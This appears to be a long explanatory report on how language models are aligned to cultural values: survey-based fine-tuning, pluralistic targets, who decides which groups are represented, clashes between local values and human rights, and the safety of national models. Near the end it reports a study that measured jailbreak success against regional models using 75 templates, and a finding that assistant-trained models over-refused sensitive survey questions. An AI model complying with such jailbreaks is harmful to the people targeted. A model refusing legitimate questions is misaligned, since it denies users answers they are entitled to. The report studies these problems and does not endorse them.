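Czolgowski and Iyasele tuned a model for some groups and measured how this affected the others. They divided respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model how important God is in the life of a person from each group, from 1 to 10. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Slovaks stand in for Poles because the seventh wave of the WVS did not cover Poland.

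| Model | Chinese groups | Slovak groups | American groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

No model was closest to its home country. Bielik and Gemma came closest to the Chinese groups, probably because 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can more easily match a public that mostly agrees than one that is divided.

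The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American: three aged 18 to 29, one aged 30 to 49 and one aged 50 to 64. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained a LoRA adapter on each group's most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. On the question about God, the error fell by an average of 16.8% for these five groups but rose by an average of 50.2% for the 23 Chinese groups.

After training, the five groups with the largest errors were all Chinese. Four were over 65 and the fifth was women aged 50 to 64. The largest error rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the adapter had learned to raise everybody's answers, which also helped the Slovak groups because they are about as religious as Americans. The average change across the 58 untargeted groups was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the damage.

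Loading the adapter only for American users would protect the Chinese groups. But the adapter moved the model closer to only six of the 12 American groups that were not targets and further from the other six, so a separate adapter for each country would not solve the problem within a country. A similar attempt to improve Qwen for five Chinese groups failed, raising the error for four of them. All these results come from a single question, and another topic might produce a different pattern.

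Training on many groups at once worked better in Singapore. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used WVS answers from 2,012 Singaporeans to define 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. The groups differed most on religious questions and least on questions about trust and membership of organisations. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer.

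The models had to predict each group's most common answer. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time without fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned seven small open models on 50 groups and tested them on the other 48, such as Malays aged 55 to 64. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points to about 62%, so the models could combine what they had learned about separate characteristics. The gains mostly disappeared when the models answered in their own words. After fine-tuning, a judging model preferred the values in their replies to those in GPT-4.1's replies only 2.2 points more often.

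The table shows results for some of the groups that the models predicted worst and best, averaged over the seven models. The error is the average distance from the correct answer as a share of the scale.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, 35 to 44 | 38% | 57% | 0.311 | 0.199 |
| Malay, 55 to 64 | 40% | 55% | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Chinese, 25 to 34 | 49% | 68% | 0.239 | 0.145 |
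| Chinese, 16 to 24 | 49% | 65% | 0.232 | 0.155 |

Tan and colleagues warn that training widened the disparity in error between groups. This is true in relative terms, since the lowest error among the groups defined by age and ethnicity was 26% below the highest before training and 33% below it afterwards. In absolute terms, the gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. Predictions were still less accurate for minorities in Singapore than for the Chinese majority, but every group's error fell.

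Dividing the population more finely also repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. The models learned only each group's most common answer, so they still leave out the views of a Malay Muslim who disagrees with most other Malay Muslims, a limitation Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

Reducing the share of Western data does not necessarily help the people a model serves worst. *Aligned but Flattened* looked at the Nigerian respondents each model matched worst. After training on data from all 14 countries, the match improved in three of the six models and worsened in the other three, though only barely in one. When the researchers left out the American and Australian data, the match worsened in all six.

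### What else could a model match?

If a country's most common answer is the wrong target, developers could use one of the three that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model reliably takes a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

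Suppose a man in the country from the opening example asks what to do about his ageing father. An Overton-pluralistic model explains the case for living together and the case for a care home, so the minority's view appears whether 40% of people hold it or 10%. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, which the *Roadmap* acknowledges may be difficult. Overton pluralism also suits advice better than action, because an assistant making the arrangements for the father has to choose one option.

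A steerable model gives advice that suits the perspective the user or operator has chosen. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most work on cultural alignment as steering. Country adapters and cultural prompts are both forms of it. Steering helps a minority only if the model offers that minority's perspective, and an adapter for a whole country offers everyone there the same perspective.

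A distributional model would recommend the family home to 60% of the people who ask and the care home to 40%, regardless of what each person believes. Researchers want this from a simulated survey, but it is a poor way to give advice because each person's answer would depend on chance. Low dispersion retention is therefore a serious fault in a survey simulator, but not necessarily in an assistant. An assistant that explained both options to everyone would also score low, yet it would serve the minority well.

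Researchers have built models for the Overton target too. One system, Modular Pluralism, combines a general model with several models trained for particular communities, and uses another model to summarise their views. A later paper, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives on its own.

### Attempts to restore the spread

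Ziaei tested several remedies, all for the distributional target. Each row shows the change from the same model without the remedy. The starting figures for a model vary slightly because some tests used only part of the data.

| Remedy | Model | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers at random (temperature 1) | Survey-tuned Tulu 3 | 57.9% → 57.9% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
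| Send 5% of questions to an untuned model | Survey-tuned Tulu 3 | 58.3% → 57.0% | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Reward correct answers | Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% → 38.6% | 0.73 → 0.70 | 1.01 → 1.00 |
| Reward answers by how common they are | Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% → 47.5% | 0.73 → 0.21 | 1.01 → 0.84 |
| Ask for the answer of one randomly drawn person | GPT-4o | 51.2% → 45.2% | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
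| Ask for percentages, then draw from them | GPT-4o | 51.2% → 39.5% | 0.61 → 1.34 | 0.63 → 0.57 |

Random sampling changed only 3.7% of the tuned model's answers, so greedy decoding did not cause their lack of variety. The DPO loss may explain it, because with Ziaei's β of 0.05, a 60–40 split would become odds of more than 3,000 to 1 at the minimum of the loss, leaving almost nothing for sampling to recover. Sampling might work better on the SFT models in *Aligned but Flattened*. Ziaei also did not test temperatures above 1.

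Rewarding common answers made the flattening much worse. The reward for each answer was the share of people in that country who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. In the opening example, the majority's answer would get a reward of 1 and the minority's 0.67, so the model gets the highest reward by never giving the minority's answer.

Sending some questions to an untuned model raised Nigeria's retention from 0.13 to 0.36. But the untuned model is right only 39% of the time, so some of the variety it adds is probably error rather than Nigerian opinion.

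Asking GPT-4o for percentages worked best on the question about wife-beating, where retention rose from 0 to 1.02. But it also produced false disagreement about whether family is important, on which nearly everyone agrees. Accuracy falls partly because the model is answering in proportion, as in the opening example, so the loss alone does not count against the method. Ziaei did not try this prompt on the survey-tuned models.

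More information about each person may help more than any of these. Ziaei cites an earlier experiment in which models given two-hour interviews with people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Few national surveys could afford interviews that long.

PLURAL is the most relevant untested case for models that give advice rather than simulate surveys. Agarwal and colleagues checked the training data for differences between people from the same country, but their main tests of the trained models used only national averages and judgments of what is typical of a country. Those tests can't show whether the Brazilian adapter still gives different advice to Brazilians who disagree with each other.

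The adapter might learn to answer a devout villager and a secular student differently, because PLURAL's questions contain personal details. But it was trained with DPO on the conflicting preferences of 100 people, which favours the majority wherever the questions look alike. A researcher could test this directly with Agarwal and colleagues' data by holding back some of the Brazilian respondents from training, putting their questions to the adapter, and counting how often it favours the reply that matches each person's own survey answers. The researcher could then compare the results for people in the majority and the minority.

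## Who decides which cultures and groups are represented?

Before anyone can test whether an adapter serves Brazilians who disagree with each other, someone must choose Brazilians as the group to serve. This choice is one of five decisions that determine whose values a model learns. Developers often inherit these decisions from a survey team, a recruitment firm or a census office, and many make them without discussion.

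| Decision | Who usually makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which unit counts as a culture | The developer, often following a survey | CultureLLM treated Jordan and Iraq together as "Arabic culture" |
| Who speaks for it | Survey teams and recruitment firms | Prolific's paid workers spoke for 75 countries in PRISM |
| Which answers to leave out | The developer, or the state by law | LKValues dropped every value that half or fewer of its respondents endorsed |
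| How much each group counts | The developer, often by default | PLURAL sampled as many people from Zimbabwe as from China |
| Who may correct or withdraw data | Whoever holds the files | Te Hiku Media controls access to the Māori recordings it collects |

### One country, several possible cultures

Researchers mostly treat a country as one culture because international surveys sample people by country. In India, this hides many differences in custom. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compared answers from five regions of the country to 515 questions about everyday customs. People within every region agreed on an answer to only 132 questions, and all five regions gave the same answer to 52 of those, about a tenth of all 515. When asked about games at a harvest festival, people in South India named jallikattu, in which young men try to hold on to a bull, while people in central India named kite flying.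 Dividing the country into regions would not remove the disagreement, since people in eastern India agreed among themselves on only 54% of the questions.

Values may vary more or less than customs do, but the choice of unit matters in the same way. In a hypothetical survey, 70% of Hindi speakers say a couple needs their parents' consent to marry, compared with 40% of the speakers of every other Indian language. In the 2011 census, 44% of Indians had Hindi as their mother tongue.

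| Unit that the developer chooses | Share who say yes | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi speakers | 70% | Yes |
| All Indians, each person counting equally | 53% | Yes |
| The 22 languages listed in India's constitution, each counting equally | 41% | No |
| Tamil speakers | 40% | No |

The same people hold the same opinions in every row, yet a developer who trains on the most common answer would end up with opposite models depending on the row, both of which could be labeled "Indian". The size of each language group also depends on who classifies the languages. The census office counts about 50 million Bhojpuri speakers as Hindi speakers, although many linguists consider Bhojpuri a separate language.

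Other units divide people differently. Grouping by language would combine Bengali-speaking Hindus in Kolkata with Bengali-speaking Muslims in Dhaka, across a national border. Grouping by religion would combine Muslims in Kerala with Muslims in Kashmir, although the two groups speak different languages and live about 2,500 kilometres apart.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset classifies annotators by ethnicity as well as country. Its categories for Indian annotators are Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and Other, and the first two are language families. A Punjabi Sikh, a Bengali Muslim and a Hindi-speaking Hindu would all count as Indo-Aryan, so a sample could be balanced on this measure and include hardly any Muslims. For France, the categories are immigrant and non-immigrant. Zhang and colleagues explain that India, France and Italy publish little or no census data on ethnicity, so they had to use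 substitutes such as language and immigration status. The categories a government chooses to count therefore limit which minorities a company can balance for.

Software menus can also determine how people are grouped. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that a list of supported languages can work as a policy even when nobody has written one. A product may support "English" or "Brazilian Portuguese" and still fail some speakers of that language, because speech varies with region, class and ethnicity.

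According to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025), most Indigenous Australians speak Aboriginal English, a variety with its own grammar, vocabulary and conventions of conversation. A developer who identifies Indigenous culture with the languages spoken before colonisation will therefore miss most Indigenous people, while one who selects "English" will treat them like all other Australians.

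### Researchers and the countries that have data

Academic researchers can usually choose only from cultures for which somebody has already collected data. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey covered four countries in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Jeripity Venkata chose ten countries from that wave for the study of personal advice, and Nigeria was the only one in sub-Saharan Africa. The Nigerian tests were in English, the official language, so they cannot show what advice a user would get in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo.

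Arif and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tested whether countries that a model represents in similar ways also have similar values. They had written scenarios for 75 countries, but the WVS covers only 43 of them, so they had to leave out the other 32. Among the 43, countries with similar representations did tend to have similar values.

Some researchers use Geert Hofstede's country scores instead. Hofstede built the original scores from questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cautions that today's scores combine unmatched samples from different periods, include some estimates, and do not show the range of opinion within a country.

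Recruiting crowd workers gets around the gaps in surveys, but a commercial platform then decides who can take part, as Prolific did for PRISM.

Even a survey with a perfect sample can mislead if the questions don't suit the people answering them. Survey interviews consist almost entirely of direct questions, but Hutchinson and colleagues report that Indigenous Australians tend to find direct questions awkward or offensive, and that some agree with a non-Indigenous questioner without fully understanding the question.

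The same word can also mean different things to different groups. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal, for whom *demokaraasi* has more to do with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. If a Wolof speaker and a Swede both tell an interviewer that they support democracy, they may support different things, but a model trained on their answers would not learn the difference.

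Survey respondents have almost no say over how their answers are used. Fieldworkers collected the answers behind PLURAL between 2017 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, so hardly anyone could have agreed to this use. The Brazilian woman who would never join an unofficial strike cannot tell Agarwal and colleagues if a model invented the wrong reasons for her answer. Survey teams remove names to protect respondents, which also makes it practically impossible to go back and ask them.

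### A company chooses five countries

Meta made most of the decisions behind Community Alignment. Both the dataset and the earlier YouGov survey cover the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain why they chose these five. The five countries have about a quarter of the world's people. None is in Africa or East Asia, and none has a Muslim majority. Three are rich Western countries, and models already match the values of people in such countries best.

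Within each country, Meta asked its recruitment firm for annotators who resembled the country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education. This makes sense for a company improving a product for its customers, but it gives less weight to people who don't use chatbots, in some cases perhaps because the answers don't suit them.

Auditors graded the annotators' written explanations, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Some checks simply tested attention, such as whether a person noticed that three of the four replies had nothing to do with the question. Grading explanations is more subjective, and because Meta required them in English, auditors could mistake poor English for carelessness.

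The number of annotators from each country also affects how much influence its people have, probably unintentionally. India has 1,192 annotators and Italy has 531, so each Indian annotator represents about 1.2 million people and each Italian annotator about 110,000. If annotators in both countries made similar numbers of comparisons, training on the pooled data would give an Italian about eleven times the influence of an Indian.

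An outside advisory group reviewed the plans and commented on the design. The annotators did not help choose the countries, the ethnic categories or the subjects that Meta excluded from its prepared messages. Meta published the data with details about the annotators, so other developers can find gaps and reweight the data. They cannot do this with the private preference data used to train most commercial models.

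### Latam-GPT and its backers

Public bodies are in principle more accountable than a company, and Latam-GPT's backers present it as a way for Latin America to decide for itself. At the launch in February 2026, Chile's science minister, Aldo Valle, said that the region "cannot simply be a passive user or recipient" of AI systems. Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026) lists contributions from universities, libraries, foundations, government bodies and civil society groups in countries including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay.

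Chile nevertheless has the most control. Its national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project, and its science ministry coordinated the support of the other countries, according to Marca Chile (2026), a site that promotes the country abroad.

Sources disagree about who provided most of the budget of about $550,000. Marca Chile says it came mainly from CAF, a regional development bank owned mainly by governments, while Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* puts CENIA's share at about $300,000 and CAF's at $250,000. American companies supplied much of the technology. CENIA started from Meta's Llama and prepared the first version for Amazon's cloud, and TeleSemana has reported that Microsoft will contribute $250,000 in computing credits.

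The contributing institutions also shaped the text. Brookings mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Documents like these reflect the views of judges and educators much more than those of a Colombian farmer.

At its launch, Latam-GPT worked mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and its developers planned to add Indigenous languages later. Three months earlier, Brookings had said that the training corpus already included those languages. Both accounts could be right if the corpus contains some Indigenous text but too little for the model to use the languages well.

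According to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT*, the first Indigenous languages included will be Rapa Nui and Mapudungun, both spoken in Chile, and those of other countries will follow. Rapa Nui has a few thousand speakers, while Quechua has about eight million, mostly in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador. CENIA may have practical reasons for this order, such as existing contacts with the Rapa Nui and Mapuche peoples, but a regional vote weighted by number of speakers would be very unlikely to produce it. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that it will probably take "at least a decade" to represent the region's full diversity.

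### China sets values by law

In China, the state decides which values a public chatbot must uphold. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including democracy, freedom, patriotism and harmony. A developer could not work out from these words alone how a model should answer a question.

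The Measures are more specific about what a model must not produce. They prohibit content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image, or promotes ethnic hatred. They also require developers to guard against ethnic and religious discrimination when selecting training data.

A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these rules. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable. In most countries, developers decide for themselves which political answers to filter out.

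These rules do not refer to any survey of Chinese opinion, so a change in what most Chinese people believe would not by itself change which answers a model is allowed to give. The rules may also have little effect on much of the values in a model's answers, since Nguyen and Ahmad's Chinese models were in the same half of the map as American ones. The law may therefore mainly affect answers about politics, while the training data shape advice about work and family.

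### Communities that run their own projects

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers and volunteers who have worked on African languages since 2019. Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of co-authors described its approach in a 2020 paper on machine translation. People who speak a language help to choose and translate texts, train models and judge the results, and those without formal training can co-author the research. By then the network had benchmarks for more than 30 languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them. Hutchinson and colleagues present Masakhane as an alternative to projects that treat speakers only as a source of data.

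Masakhane ran its own research but did not control the text it used. Its early translation models relied heavily on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, because few other texts existed in so many African languages. When Masakhane asked for permission to use the collection, the Jehovah's Witnesses refused. For some languages, the largest available corpus therefore reflected the outlook of one religious movement, and a publisher based in the United States controlled its use.

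Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controls both the data and the research. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud and gathered about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (Koc, 2025) reports that the broadcaster's speech recogniser transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies.

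Te Hiku does not release the recordings for general use. Its licence describes Te Hiku as a guardian of the data rather than an owner, and requires that the benefits go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, argues that Indigenous communities need to govern their own data to avoid digital disenfranchisement.

Both projects concern language skills rather than values, but Te Hiku's arrangement could work for values too. A Māori organisation could ask its members to choose between replies about caring for elders, train an adapter on their choices, and decide who may use it.

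Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, uses Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, to explain what such authority involves. Somebody has to authorise data collection, define acceptable uses, identify and correct the errors that matter, and decide whether others may reuse the data. Community Alignment's annotators did none of this, because they only supplied data. Aya's volunteers had somewhat more power because they could edit one another's entries, but anyone may now use the finished dataset.

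Chang expects communities with real authority to catch cultural errors that developers miss, and offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. A fairly easy test would be to have two groups review the same model, giving only one the power to order corrections.

### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles in 2019. They complement the earlier FAIR guidelines for open science, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Alliance was concerned that easier sharing does not by itself protect the people the data describe, and may mostly help those who already have the means to exploit it. CARE is voluntary. It was not written for language models, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

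| Principle | What it asks for | What it could mean for data on values |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gains from the data | Paid local jobs, a share of licence fees, or a free assistant for the local clinic |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples govern data about themselves | The community agrees before collection starts and decides who may train on the data |
| Responsibility | People who use the data account for how they use it and support the community's own skills | The developer reports which models used the data and trains local staff |
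| Ethics | The community's rights and wellbeing come first, including in future uses | Records state where the data came from, and a new use needs new consent |

Consent means little unless it is given for a specific use. A village that agrees to help with a dictionary has not agreed to a chatbot that gives marriage advice in its name. Zaghouani recommends clear rules on consent and access, review boards that include community representatives, and a way to obtain redress. Consent also requires that a community be truly able to say no, so its authority to control implies a right to refuse inclusion altogether.

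Withdrawing data later is harder, and the difficulty depends on the stage of training that used the data. The holder of a dataset can delete a file, but text used in pretraining has affected billions of weights, and the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. A community that holds its own LoRA adapter can delete it or stop licensing it, and the model goes back to what it was. None of these steps helps once somebody has released the weights publicly, as CENIA did with Latam-GPT, because nobody can recall the copies.

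### Mexico's disagreement about inclusion

Indigenous people in Mexico disagree about whether they want their languages in AI models. In September 2026, Moisés Hilario López, a Mixtec engineer, addressed the country's Congress in his own language. He proposed living digital archives of Indigenous languages and AI trained on the voices of elders, according to Saldaña and Méndez (2026) in *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud*.

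Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist and Ayuujk speaker from Oaxaca, wants communities to decide first whether they need the technology, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes. AIthropology Lab's *Una lengua no es un evento* (2026) contrasts this view with a UNESCO session on AI and living heritage, where questions about community participation started from existing applications. By then, a community can influence how the software works but can no longer decide whether anyone should build it.

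Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, rejects the idea that a language revives once an AI system has learned it. He argues that planning and passing it on to children keep a language alive, and that having it in a model is no use "if the code is not ours".

Some groups have begun discussing AI before any project reaches them. In May 2026, Rising Voices, which supports Indigenous digital activists, brought together fifteen speakers of Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in Chiapas to discuss whether they wanted to engage with AI at all, and on what terms. Meanwhile, Update Me's *Desarrollan inteligencia artificial para comprender lenguas indígenas de México* (2026) reported in November that AI firms were already training a model on Indigenous languages spoken in Mexico and expected first results in about a year.

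### Objections to community control

**Leaders may not speak for members.** Asking a community for consent assumes that somebody can give it on the community's behalf. A council of older men might approve a dataset that teaches a model how young women should behave. A developer who consulted only López would get a different answer from one who consulted only Aguilar Gil. Chang accepts that a community's members have different interests and that some have less chance to take part than others.

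The same objection applies with more force to a company or a ministry, which is further from the people concerned. A council is therefore the better choice, but the young women would gain more from rules that let each contributor leave their own data out, and from a dataset that records disagreement instead of one approved answer.

**Participation can become unpaid labour.** Aya's volunteers received no pay. Hutchinson and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" and note that projects often invite communities to take part without giving them power over decisions. They add that Indigenous people are less likely than outsiders to start language technology projects or control the budgets. Masakhane offers authorship, which helps an aspiring researcher more than a translator who needs a wage.

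Meta paid its annotators well, but they had less say over their project than Masakhane's volunteers had over theirs. A community negotiating with a developer should therefore ask for pay and decision rights separately, because getting one does not guarantee the other.

**Restricted data can keep a group out of general models.** When Kiado Cruz, a Zapotec researcher, spoke to an AI assistant in his language, it responded with an apology for not understanding him. If communities hold back their data, the assistants that most people use will continue to serve them poorly. The harm may be even greater for values than for language, because an assistant can report that it doesn't understand Zapotec, but it will still give advice in Spanish when it has learned nothing about Zapotec values. The user may not notice whose values that advice reflects.

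Restrictions can be partial, however. A licence can allow a company to train on the data for a fee or for a stated purpose, which gives the community something to bargain with. Refusal is also less effective than this objection assumes, because it protects recordings in a private archive much better than material on the open web. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori, and people at Te Hiku publicly criticised the company for using their language without consent.

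A government that complains of foreign bias may build a model that reflects only its own majority and silences minorities at home. Latam-GPT has put off support for Indigenous languages. In China, the rules that forbid ethnic discrimination also forbid inciting separatism, so a chatbot cannot safely present a Tibetan or Uyghur case for independence as a legitimate view, no matter how many Tibetans or Uyghurs hold it.

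Supporters of regional models can reply that a shared model is a starting point for others to adapt. Brookings describes Latam-GPT as a foundation that countries can fine-tune for their own needs. Because the weights are public, a Mapuche organisation could do the same without asking permission. It would still need money, text and engineers, and its version would not reach Mapuche people who use a hospital or airline chatbot built on the standard model. CENIA could reach them by giving Mapuche organisations a say in the standard model, for example by letting them write some of the tests it must pass before release.

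## What if local values conflict with safety rules or individual rights?

Even a community that governs its own data may hold views that an assistant should not act on. For example, respondents to the World Values Survey rate wife-beating on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The table gives the unweighted answers from respondents in Armenia, the United States, Lebanon and Iraq.

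| Country | 1 (never) | 2 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 92% | 6% | 1% |
| United States | 87% | 9% | 3% |
| Lebanon | 54% | 40% | 5% |
| Iraq | 48% | 40% | 12% |

Armenians rejected wife-beating more often than Americans did, so the answers do not divide neatly into Western and non-Western.

In Iraq, the most common answer is 1, but the median is 2 and 52% of people answered above 1. So whether a tuned model ever condones the beating would depend on whether its developer targets the most common answer, the median or the full range of opinion.

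A survey can show that people hold a view, but not that the view is right or that an assistant should pass it on. PLURAL's filter does not solve this problem, because it selects beliefs about what people ought to do, and these include beliefs about what a husband may do. Agreement among the people at risk does not solve it either, because a woman who accepts wife-beating cannot consent to it on behalf of other women. According to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, 89.5% of women in Guinea saw at least one reason that justifies the practice, compared with less than 5% in Peru and Colombia.

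Opinion also changes. King's College London's *Social attitudes in the UK and beyond* reports that the share of British people who consider homosexuality justifiable had risen to 66% by 2022, after four decades of increasingly liberal views. In the survey behind such figures, respondents hear only the word "homosexuality" and rate it on a scale from 1 to 10, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025). A father's answer of "never" therefore doesn't show what he would want an assistant to tell his own son.

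### One request, three possible replies

Suppose two women in Iraq send an assistant the same message. Each says that her husband hit her because she went out without telling him and that her mother thinks she should apologise, and asks what to do. One woman agrees with her mother and the other does not, but the assistant cannot tell which is which.

One position is that a model should **follow the values of the society it serves**. The best argument for this is that outsiders lack the authority to overrule those values. Nobody in Iraq elected an American company to correct their views on marriage, and outsiders have often presented their own customs as universal morals. Iraqis also have to live with the results of the advice, and a reply that assumes a nearby shelter and helpful police could put a woman in more danger.

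A model fine-tuned to match the more permissive half of the Iraqi answers would tell both women to apologise. The woman who agrees with her mother would get the advice she expected and remain at risk. The other would hear her mother's view again from the one adviser she has outside her family. The argument from authority is also weak here, because 48% of the Iraqis interviewed answered "never", and a company that follows the rest is still choosing between local views.

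**The same minimum rights should apply everywhere.** Rights exist largely to protect people from those around them, including majorities, so they cannot depend on survey results. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount". OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* applies these "red-line principles" to every deployment, including its programme for individual countries. With these minimum rights in place, the assistant would tell both women that the violence was not their fault, ask whether they are safe and help them plan.

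A minimum list of rights that local values cannot override is difficult to set because someone has to choose the rights and decide how to apply them when they conflict. A long list could bring back the developer's own views on family and religion, presented as rights.

Models also apply rights unevenly. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They put the scenarios to 11 models in eight languages, and GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed the limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme case was GPT-3.5, an old model, which scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also endorsed limits on economic, social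 and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights. Instructions to defend either individual rights or government authority changed their scores substantially.

A high score is not always a mistake, since a government may have good reason to restrict movement after an earthquake. Machine translation may also explain some of the variation. Still, if the floor shifts with the user's language, Hindi speakers would get less protection than Spanish speakers.

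**The assistant could describe local norms without endorsing them.** It would explain how people in Iraq see the matter, what the law provides and what the woman's options are, and leave the judgment to her. This respects her ability to decide and keeps the company from acting as a moral judge. OpenAI gives a related reason for not training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society: the company would then be ruling on morality very broadly.

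Describing Iraqi attitudes suits a student writing an essay about them. It is a poor reply to someone who has just been hit, because it treats the violence as an open question. The woman who agrees with her mother could easily read it as confirmation. The other woman might be glad to learn how many Iraqis share her view, if the description is accurate.

*The Alignment Veto* compared 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models with assistant training refused questions on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence about twice as often as harmless questions. Asking the models how an average person in the country would answer reduced the refusals and brought their average answers closer to the surveys, but it also narrowed the range of answers. Such answers would probably leave out the views of some people who disagree with their neighbours.

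The most defensible policy combines the three. A short list of fixed rules would cover violence, coercion and threats to life. On other matters, such as whether parents should live with their children, the assistant would follow local values. It would also describe local norms whenever they affect what a person can safely do. The fixed rules would also limit which views an Overton-pluralistic model treats as reasonable. Where a government dictates what chatbots may say, as China's does, a developer may have to choose between keeping these rules and operating in that market.

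Suppose a gay man asks whether to come out to his parents in a country where most people think homosexuality is never justifiable. Whatever the local values, the assistant should not tell him that he needs a cure. But it should discuss the law, his parents' likely reaction and what he would do if they threw him out. If it simply encouraged him to be open, as it might encourage someone in Amsterdam, he could get hurt. Good cultural data can therefore make an assistant safer even where the assistant should not adopt the majority's values.

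### How safe are home-grown models?

Regional developers have to build any such floor into their models, and the available evidence suggests that several have not. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Eight came from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden, and the other two were the American models GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

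The researchers tested how well the models understood each society with 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, mostly from citizenship, school and civil service exams. To test safety, they wrote ten harmful requests, such as how to exploit elderly people financially, and put each into 75 jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. The last column shows how many of the resulting 750 attacks succeeded.

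| Model | Home country | Language tested | Correct | GPT-4o on the same test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | China | Chinese | 85% | 82% | 61% |
| Qwen2-7B | China | Chinese | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Mistral-123B | France | French | 95% | 98% | 57% |
| Ministral-8B | France | French | 87% | 98% | 74% |
| HyperClovaX | South Korea | Korean | 72% | 88% | not tested |
| Exaone3-7.8B | South Korea | Korean | 45% | 88% | 37% |
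| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thailand | Thai | 46% | 73% | 34% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Sweden | Norwegian | 61% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama3-8B | United States | English | 97% | 100% | 16% |

Only the Chinese models beat GPT-4o on their own society. GPT-4o is probably far larger than most of the others, so Llama3-8B is a fairer comparison for the Thai and Swedish models, which are based on Llama3. Llama3-8B scored 47% in Thai and 62% in Norwegian, about the same as the Thai and Swedish models respectively. The Swedish model also had to answer questions about Norway rather than Sweden. Both Korean models, however, beat Llama3-8B, which scored 38% in Korean.

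Fifteen native speakers then rated the models' replies to questions about local etiquette and customs. For cultural fit, GPT-4o scored 4.8 out of 5 in Korean, compared with 4.3 for HyperClovaX, and 5.0 in Norwegian, compared with 1.8 for the Swedish model. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.7 to 4.3, at continuing a passage from a Korean novel. With so few raters per language, only the large differences are informative. Most of these tests also concern facts and customs rather than values.

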